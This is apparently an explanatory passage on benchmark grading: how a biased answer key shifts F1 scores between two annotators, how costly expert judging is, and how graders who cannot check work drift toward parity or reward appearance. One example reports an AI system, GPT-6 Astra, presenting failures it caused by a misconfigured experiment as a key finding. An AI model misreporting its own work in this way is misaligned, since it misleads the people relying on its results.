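Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, measured how much a score depends on the answer key by changing only the key. They used a benchmark in which annotators mark personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators, A and B, had independently labelled nearly every text. The benchmark's developers combined the two sets of labels into the released key, and expert reviewers later labelled about a tenth of the texts from scratch.

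Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated each annotator's work as an output and calculated its F1 against both keys, using the 2,628 texts that had all these labels. A marked passage counted as correct only if its start, end and type all matched the key.

| Output | F1 against the shipped key | F1 against the reviewers' key | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A, all languages | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
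| Annotator B, all languages | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| Annotator A, Hindi | 90.29 | 82.74 | −7.55 |
| Annotator B, Hindi | 86.32 | 84.04 | −2.28 |

A's overall lead of 2.83 points disappeared. The gap between the annotators shifted by 2.95 points (95% confidence interval 1.97 to 3.87), which is unlikely to be due to chance. In Hindi, A went from 3.97 points ahead to 1.30 points behind, though that deficit could be noise.

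The shipped key favoured A because of an undocumented default. When the annotators disagreed, the developers' procedure sent some texts for a third round of labelling and kept A's version for 98.7% of the rest. This happened on 10.6% of all the texts. As a result, the shipped key matched A's labels exactly on 83.4% of the 2,628 texts and B's on 76.1%, while the reviewers' key matched each on about 70.5%. A got full marks wherever the shipped key had copied A's labels, because those labels were being compared with themselves.

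It is unclear how much of the shift would remain without this copying. The shipped key matched neither annotator on only 135 texts. On those, A's lead was close to zero, but the confidence interval ran from −4.5 to +4.5 points. The size of the effect on models' scores is also unknown, because the outputs being scored were human labels. A model that happened to follow A's habits would presumably gain from the shipped key too.

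The reviewers' key is not necessarily the correct one. When the annotators marked the same passage, they agreed on its type about 97% of the time. They mostly disagreed about where a passage should begin or end, such as whether to include a title in a name or a country code in a phone number. Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers keep every annotator's labels, check how often the key matches each annotator's, and publish how much scores change when the key changes.

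### What human judges have to check

Blind comparison needs the most expert time for each new model. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on an average comparison, so 1,980 separate comparisons would take about 2,000 hours or more. Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a task, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes an expert needed to do it. Experts can write a rubric's criteria once and reuse them, although someone still has to decide whether each output meets them. An answer key needs experts mainly at the start and when there is a dispute. But the right expert may be hard to find. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their problems.

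If graders can't check the work, a blind comparison drifts towards an even split, which looks like parity. Suppose that the model's work is truly better on a share p of tasks, and that graders can tell which version is better in a share c of comparisons and guess in the rest. The model then wins

c × p + (1 − c)/2

If the model is better on only 10% of tasks, it wins 10% of comparisons when graders are perfect, 30% when they guess half the time, and 50% when they always guess.

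Graders who can't check the content may go by appearance instead of guessing. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, and Claude won more often. This doesn't show that graders overlooked errors, since layout is part of a slide deck's quality, and the most common reason Claude lost was that it hadn't followed instructions.

A judge who uses a rubric but can't check the work may give credit for claims that only look sound. In an example from Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusions might have counted this as a discovery, because seeing the mistake required looking at how the experiment was set up.

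If nobody can check a faulty answer key, a model's correct answers are marked wrong, as Astra's would have been if the experts had not looked at them again. The experts could settle those cases because the calculations had right answers. Whether a title is part of a name, by contrast, depends on a convention, so the benchmark's designers have to choose one and tell everyone whose work they score.
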